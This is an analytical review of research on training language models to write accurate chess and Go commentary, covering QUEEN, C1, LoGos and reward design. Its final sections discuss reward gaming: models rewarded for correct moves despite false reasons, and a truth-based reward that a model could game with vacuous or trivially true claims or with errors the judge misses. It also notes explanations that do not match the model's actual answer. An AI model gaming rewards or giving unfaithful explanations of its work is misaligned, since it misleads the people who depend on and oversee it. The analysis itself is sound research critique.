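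The makers of two smaller products describe how they supply facts, but not how they check the finished text. *AI Chess Coach*, about the site chesscoach.dev, lists engine analysis, a readable form of the board, careful prompts and examples of annotated games. It also shows how the coach might explain the same move to players of different strengths. The advanced version mentions the queen move to c5, the bishop on c8 and the pawn move b6. The beginner's version names no squares, so beginners, who are least able to spot an error, get the fewest details to check.

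*Why a chess coach shouldn’t be allowed to invent the position*, by the developer of Zen, insists that the explanation must follow the analysis, but admits that this is "not a solved problem" and that quiet positions are hard to explain. The sample review criticizes a white rook's check on f8. According to the review, Black could have taken the rook, and if White's pawn on e7 then promoted, Black's rook would capture the new queen. But the pawn could promote by capturing Black's rook on f8, and Black would then need a second rook to recapture. The review mentions only one, so readers need the diagram to judge its main argument.

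ChessAgine, an open-source analysis tool, now has an optional setting that tells the model to check its previous answer for hallucinations and rewrite it if necessary. In *ChessAgine V2 Release Notes*, the tool's developer, who posts as Noobmasterplayer123, writes that hallucination has been a problem since the project began and that good models usually catch their own mistakes.

The release notes include two of these checks, and neither resulted in a correction. Yet one of the approved answers puts the same knight on two squares, stating that White's pawn on e5 restricts Black's "Knight on f6 (which is currently on e7)". The model may have meant that the pawn keeps the knight from reaching f6.

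## Training models to connect the board with the prose

A model that looks up facts as it writes still has to look up the right ones every time. Several teams have instead tried to train the knowledge into the model. A program can grade a chess move almost instantly, but grading a sentence takes much more work, so most of these teams graded only the moves.

### A chess network inside a language model

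*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, describes QUEEN, which joins two existing networks. One is a version of Leela that plays at a near-superhuman level without searching ahead. The other is SmolLM3-3B, which is closely related to the small model that wrote "is a ko" about an empty Go board.

Leela represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square. To connect it to the language model, Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 new blocks between SmolLM3's layers. Leaving out some details, each block updates the activations $d$ at the current word like this:

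$$d \leftarrow d + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64} a_s v_s$$

Here $v_s$ comes from Leela's numbers for square $s$. The weights $a_s$ add up to 1 and set how much each square contributes at that word. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the new blocks change nothing until training adjusts it. This mechanism, called cross-attention, gives SmolLM3 access to the whole board at every word, so it doesn't have to count through a FEN line. The team also gave every square and every type of piece its own token, because SmolLM3's tokeniser treated square names inconsistently.

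At first, SmolLM3 can't interpret Leela's numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could work out, in four stages of increasing difficulty:

| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after one to eight moves | What is on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
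| Moves after one to eight moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after the pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

Both original networks stayed fixed during these stages. GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote 15,000 example explanations for about $650, and the team kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake by Stockfish's standard. Training the model on these produced the first complete version, PAWN-1.

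Two other versions left out one component each:

| Version | First move not a mistake, tactical puzzles | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| PAWN-1 | 73.9% | 1782 |
| Text list of the pieces instead of Leela | 9.7% | 514 |
| Leela, but no board questions | 1.3% | 514 |

The method gives a rating of 514 to a model that loses all its games. The text list contained every piece and its square, so missing information about the board can't explain the collapse. But besides piece locations, Leela's activations encode threats and strong continuations, which SmolLM3 can't easily compute from a list.

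The comparison therefore shows that a strong player's calculations help a model choose moves. It doesn't show that cross-attention makes prose more accurate than a text list would, because Bhaskar and colleagues measured only the moves. The version with the list also had no connecting blocks to train, and the researchers don't specify which weights they trained on the board questions instead.

### Merging explanations of the next positions

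To improve PAWN-1, Bhaskar and colleagues adapted the Bellman update, a rule for working out the value of a position from the positions that can follow it. If $V(p)$ is the value for the player to move and $p_m$ is the position after move $m$, then

$$V(p) = \max_m \left[-V(p_m)\right].$$

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. If three candidate moves lead to positions worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent, the first is best and is worth +2.25 to the player.

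QUEEN's training does something similar with text. PAWN-1 names three promising moves and writes an explanation of each resulting position. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges these into one explanation of the original position. Training on the merged text teaches the next version to write, from the original position alone, an explanation that PAWN-1 could produce only by looking one move ahead. Seven such rounds, most with about 250,000 examples, turned PAWN-1 into QUEEN.

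Stockfish supplies a good move if all three candidates are mistakes, cuts each predicted line before its first illegal or mistaken move, and provides the final numerical evaluation. The team also discards a merged explanation if its line is worse than the original line. None of these steps checks whether a supposed fork attacks two pieces.

Suppose PAWN-3 wrongly describes a good but quiet knight move as a fork. Qwen's instructions are to use only what the three explanations contain and not to "repair their analysis", so it keeps the false claim. Stockfish rates the move as good, and the sentence becomes training text for PAWN-4. If the checks accept explanations with false sentences as often as those with true ones, the proportion of false sentences stays the same in later rounds.

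Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that invented motifs can spread in this way. They graded only the finished model's prose, so it is unclear whether the later rounds added errors or just preserved PAWN-1's errors.

The sample they print from QUEEN contains an error of this kind, describing a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square" when Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Later moves in the same analysis, such as Ne6, fit a knight on f8, so QUEEN probably tracked the knight's position correctly but added a familiar phrase about undeveloped pieces.

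In another experiment, the team replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with text from templates. A program computed features such as undefended pawns and connected pawns, and described the largest changes in fixed phrases. This version was rated 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the main version at that stage, so strong play didn't require a frontier model's prose.

Its printed sample also contains an error. It describes a black bishop on d6 as "on the long diagonal where it eyes h2". The bishop is on a diagonal that leads to h2, but the long diagonals run from corner to corner and neither passes through d6. The sample reads like a chess magazine, not like the templates, so Qwen probably produced much of the wording during the merging, and that step can also introduce false descriptions.

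### A strong player with weaker prose

QUEEN's final rating was 2697, close to the Lichess blitz rating of a typical grandmaster (2730). GPT-5.6-Sol also graded explanations by QUEEN and four other models, itself included, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Rating | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
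| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | Lost every game | 2.16 | 4.94 |

Each rating comes from 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines. Counting every game as a win or a loss gives QUEEN's rating a margin of error of roughly 160 points either way. Its lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 2539 to 2434 partway through training may well be.

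Under the grading instructions, an explanation gets a 3 for conceptual coherence if it is generally right but makes serious false claims about motifs, and a 2 if such claims dominate. QUEEN's average is between 2 and 3. GPT-5.6-Sol's average is below 4, the grade for explanations with only a few wrong terms.

The judge had the FEN, Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic check of the explanation's main line. It had no tools for looking up a square or confirming a pin, so its grades depend on its own reading of the board. It also graded itself, and it had written QUEEN's first training examples at a lower reasoning setting. The paper includes no human grades for comparison.

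Bhaskar and colleagues also told the judge not to penalize any model for mistakes about square colours, because QUEEN may receive the board flipped from top to bottom, which turns every light square dark. The judge would therefore not have penalized Gemini for the "dark-squared Bishop on d5" described in one of the bug reports.

Even a true explanation might not describe how QUEEN chose its move, because QUEEN could take the move directly from Leela and then write a justification. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, and they conclude that it doesn't simply reproduce Leela's choice. But an imperfect copy of Leela would also often choose differently when several moves are equally good. Altering the explanation and measuring whether the move changed would be more informative.

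### Exercises in the rules before commentary

Kim and colleagues first trained an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, on 200,000 exercises that follow from the rules of chess and 100,000 positions paired with Stockfish's best move. In some exercises, the model writes the position after a given move, and in the others it names a legal move. They then trained it on 5,000 commentaries from books and websites, after a filter had removed annotations that contradicted the engine.

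A judge with chess tools checked the resulting commentary on 50 positions. The table gives the share of claims that were entirely correct, followed by the sub-claim error rate:

| Training | Commentary from FEN | Commentary from ASCII boards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1%, 61.5% | 17.1%, 56.6% |
| Commentary only | 33.7%, 39.0% | 44.0%, 32.2% |
| Warm-up in FEN, then commentary | 50.7%, 23.2% | 41.7%, 35.7% |
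| Warm-up in ASCII, then commentary | 44.0%, 36.3% | 51.0%, 27.9% |

This method has the most direct evidence of any in this section that it makes commentary more accurate, because the judge checked the sentences against the board. The warm-up helped most when it used the same board format as the commentary. An ASCII warm-up also helped with FEN commentary, but a FEN warm-up did not help with ASCII commentary. The test used 50 positions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

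The experiment doesn't isolate the rules exercises, however. The warm-up also included the best-move examples, which spell out Stockfish's lines and evaluations, and no version of the commentary test used those examples alone. Kim and colleagues did make that comparison for choosing moves, where adding the rules exercises raised Qwen3-8B's success rate with ASCII boards only from 18.1% to 20.1%. If the exercises account for much of the improvement in commentary, they help a model describe the board far more than they help it play.

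Training also changed the types of error. Before training, Qwen3-8B made many board comprehension errors, along with illegal continuations and false tactical claims. Training on commentary substantially reduced the comprehension and tactical errors, with or without a warm-up. But after the ASCII warm-up, illegal move sequences were more frequent than in the untrained model.

Kim and colleagues point out that the commentary now contained longer continuations. Longer lines give the model more chances to lose track of the board. If each move has a 95% chance of being legal, a two-move line is legal about 90% of the time and a six-move line about 74%. The model had become better at describing the current position, but also more likely to write about positions it couldn't follow.

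### Explanations written from a known answer

C1, the weakest model in the comparison with QUEEN, learned from explanations written with the solution already known. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Stockfish, the "master" in master distillation, solves a puzzle and returns its principal variation. Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher, then writes four to ten sentences that lead to the solution, and a small student model trains on these explanations.

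If the teacher defended a known answer, the student might learn to justify moves without learning to find them. Zhenwei Tang and colleagues therefore prompt the teacher, Gemini, to reason as if it didn't know the solution, which they call feigned discovery. Gemini also receives the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty and its themes, such as "fork" or "pin", but is told not to mention these hints. The student gets only the position in FEN, a list of the pieces and the legal moves.

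After training on about 40,000 puzzles, the student went through reinforcement learning on another 40,000. It wrote several answers to each puzzle, and an answer earned a reward only if its final move matched Stockfish's. On 900 test puzzles, the student's rate of finding the right first move rose from near zero to 40.9% after it learned from the explanations, and to 48.1% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.8% on its own, and GPT-5 scored 76.7%.

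Zhenwei Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as "faithful, grounded". The moves are grounded in Stockfish's solution, but Gemini worded the reasons for them. Stockfish's search produces a principal variation, which contains no statement that a bishop is pinned or a king has no escape. The account of how the solution was found is also invented, because Gemini, the teacher model, had the answer before it began. In reinforcement learning, an answer with the right move and a false reason receives the same reward as one with a true reason.

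The GPT-5.6-Sol judge gave C1 4.94 for fluency and 2.16 for conceptual coherence. These scores give little support for calling C1 "grounded", though they don't measure its errors precisely.

In a critique of C1 and other chess-trained models, Ethan Tang argues that high puzzle scores can come from pattern-matching. His model KinGPT has 25 million parameters, about 160 times fewer than C1, and was trained only on positions paired with their best moves. On the same 20 puzzle themes, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1 53.6%. On puzzles about pins, KinGPT solved 62 of 100 and C1 solved 7 of 25, according to counts inferred from the published intervals.

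The two models solved different samples of puzzles, and KinGPT also got credit for alternative forced mates, which may have helped it slightly. More importantly, KinGPT trained on 13.4 million positions, more than 160 times as many as C1. Its success proves that a model can do well on these puzzles without being able to explain anything. C1 may still solve them differently, because a model with far less data may depend more on what it learned from the explanations.

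QUEEN's evaluation supports a narrower version of the criticism, that C1's skill seems to be tied to the kind of position it trained on. C1 avoided a mistake on its first move in 43.2% of tactical puzzles but only 38.8% of ordinary positions. The other four models all did better on ordinary positions, which usually have several acceptable moves, than on puzzles.

Ethan Tang also cites research in which models trained on incorrect or incoherent reasoning did as well as before, or better. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the reasoning before it is sound. This objection applies to C1 regardless of how it solves its puzzles, because Zhenwei Tang and colleagues use first-move accuracy as a proxy for reasoning quality.

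### Rewards from KataGo

In Go, Ma and colleagues trained LoGos in a similar order. They used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions from human games and put the results into a template. Each text gives the player to move, several candidate moves with their continuations, the best of those moves and, finally, a win rate. LoGos learned from these texts, from 100,000 human comments, and from worked solutions in mathematics and programming.

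Reinforcement learning followed. LoGos wrote a group of answers to the same position, and each answer's reward $r_i$ was compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If LoGos chose KataGo's best move, its reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.1\cdot\frac{10\,|\hat{w}-w|}{1+10\,|\hat{w}-w|},$$

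where $w$ is KataGo's win rate for the move and $\hat{w}$ is LoGos's estimate. With win rates written as fractions, an estimate that is off by ten percentage points lowers the reward to 0.95. KataGo's second and third choices start from 0.8 and its fourth to tenth from 0.6, with a further deduction for the winning chances they give up. Any other move in the right format earns 0.1.

The same $A_i$ applies to every token of an answer. If LoGos wrongly labels D17 a star point and then picks the best move, training reinforces the false label along with the move. This may be why human graders accepted nearly all of LoGos's moves but judged many of its explanations incorrect or ambiguous.

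The template texts still greatly improved play. The smaller version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88% of the time after the full training, but less than half the time when the first stage taught it to name moves without analysis. Training on explanatory text can thus help a model choose good moves even when nobody checks what it later writes.

Ananthula and Kumarappan designed a more detailed reward for o4-mini. The model had to return a move, a continuation of up to 12 moves and estimates of who was winning, and a program compared them with KataGo's analysis:

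| Part of the answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Rank of the move among KataGo's top choices | 35% |
| Agreement with the start of KataGo's main line | 30% |
| Error in the win rate | 15% |
| Error in the score lead | 15% |
| Correct format and no more than 150 words | 5% |

An illegal move made the whole score zero, though o4-mini had up to two chances to repair an illegal continuation. The team reports only the trial run that produced o4-mini's three Go commentaries, which involved no training on the rewards. The best of about 20 answers for each position scored 0.308 on average. The highest score, 0.915, came in an opening with nine stones.

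On boards with more than 100 stones, most scores were close to 0.05, which is what an answer gets for its format alone, so o4-mini usually found a legal move but got almost nothing else right. Crowded boards are harder to read and require deeper calculation, which could explain the low scores. An upside-down board in the prompt would also produce this pattern, because many openings, unlike crowded positions, look much the same when flipped.

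None of the five parts tests whether the commentary is true. An answer could describe white stones as black and still score 1.0 if its move, continuation and estimates matched KataGo's.

### What a reward for true commentary would have to check

One alternative is to reward commentary for resembling what people wrote. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes LLAMIA, a chess model trained partly in this way. GPT-4o compares LLAMIA's notes on single moves with human annotations. For longer commentary, the reward also includes BLEU-2, a measure of shared words and pairs of neighbouring words.

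Suppose the human comment is "the knight on f3 attacks the pawn on e5" and the model writes d5 instead of e5. Eight of its nine words and seven of its eight word pairs match, so

$$\text{BLEU-2} = \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{9}\times\tfrac{7}{8}} \approx 0.88.$$

A correct comment in different words, such as "e5 is under fire from White's knight", gets a BLEU-2 score of zero because it shares no word pair with the original. GPT-4o may detect the wrong square when it compares the texts, but the error barely lowers the BLEU-2 score.

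A training reward for true commentary would have to check every factual claim against the position it refers to, and check whether words such as "because" and "forced" are justified. Hebbar and colleagues' ACT-Eval does this for evaluation.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can remove a specific type of false claim even when play doesn't improve. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that a chess model made fewer illegal moves after such training and stopped claiming checkmates that didn't exist, while its move accuracy levelled off. A program can easily check whether a move is legal or a position is checkmate, but it can't easily check a claim that a knight dominates the centre.

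Checking truth alone would encourage a model to write very little. If the reward were the share of claims that are correct, "White has a king" would earn full marks. Adding up points for each claim creates a different problem. Let a true claim earn $v$ points and a false one lose $\lambda$. A claim that has probability $p$ of being true is then worth making only if

$$p\,v > \lambda(1-p).$$

Without tools, about 54% of GPT-5.4's atomic claims passed ACT-Eval. If each passing claim gained $v = 1$ point and each failing claim lost $\lambda = 2$, a claim would score 0.54 − 0.92 = −0.38 points on average. "Both sides must play carefully" contains nothing to check and scores zero, so training would favour it over a typical checkable claim. With a small enough penalty, guessing would raise the score instead, and whatever the penalty, the model could gain points by listing where the pieces stand.

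The value $v$ therefore has to depend on how much a claim helps the reader. Gold atoms could supply $v$ for the ideas an expert mentioned. A program could also test each claim on other positions from the same game and give less credit to those that are true almost everywhere. This would reduce the credit for "White has a king", but it couldn't separate important facts from rare and useless ones.

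The judge's mistakes matter more in training than in an audit, because a model rewarded by ACT-Eval's judge would earn full points for the kinds of errors the judge misses and could learn to make more of them. Developers would need people or a different judge to check samples of the commentary during training, or the score could rise while the commentary got worse.

Ananthula and Kumarappan likewise argue that the reward has to act on the text the model generates, not on its activations. They propose having a verifier score a short formal claim that follows the explanation. But the model in their code experiment gave correct labels alongside explanations of the wrong program. A verifier that scored only the formal claim would have accepted those answers, so it has to check the explanation as well.
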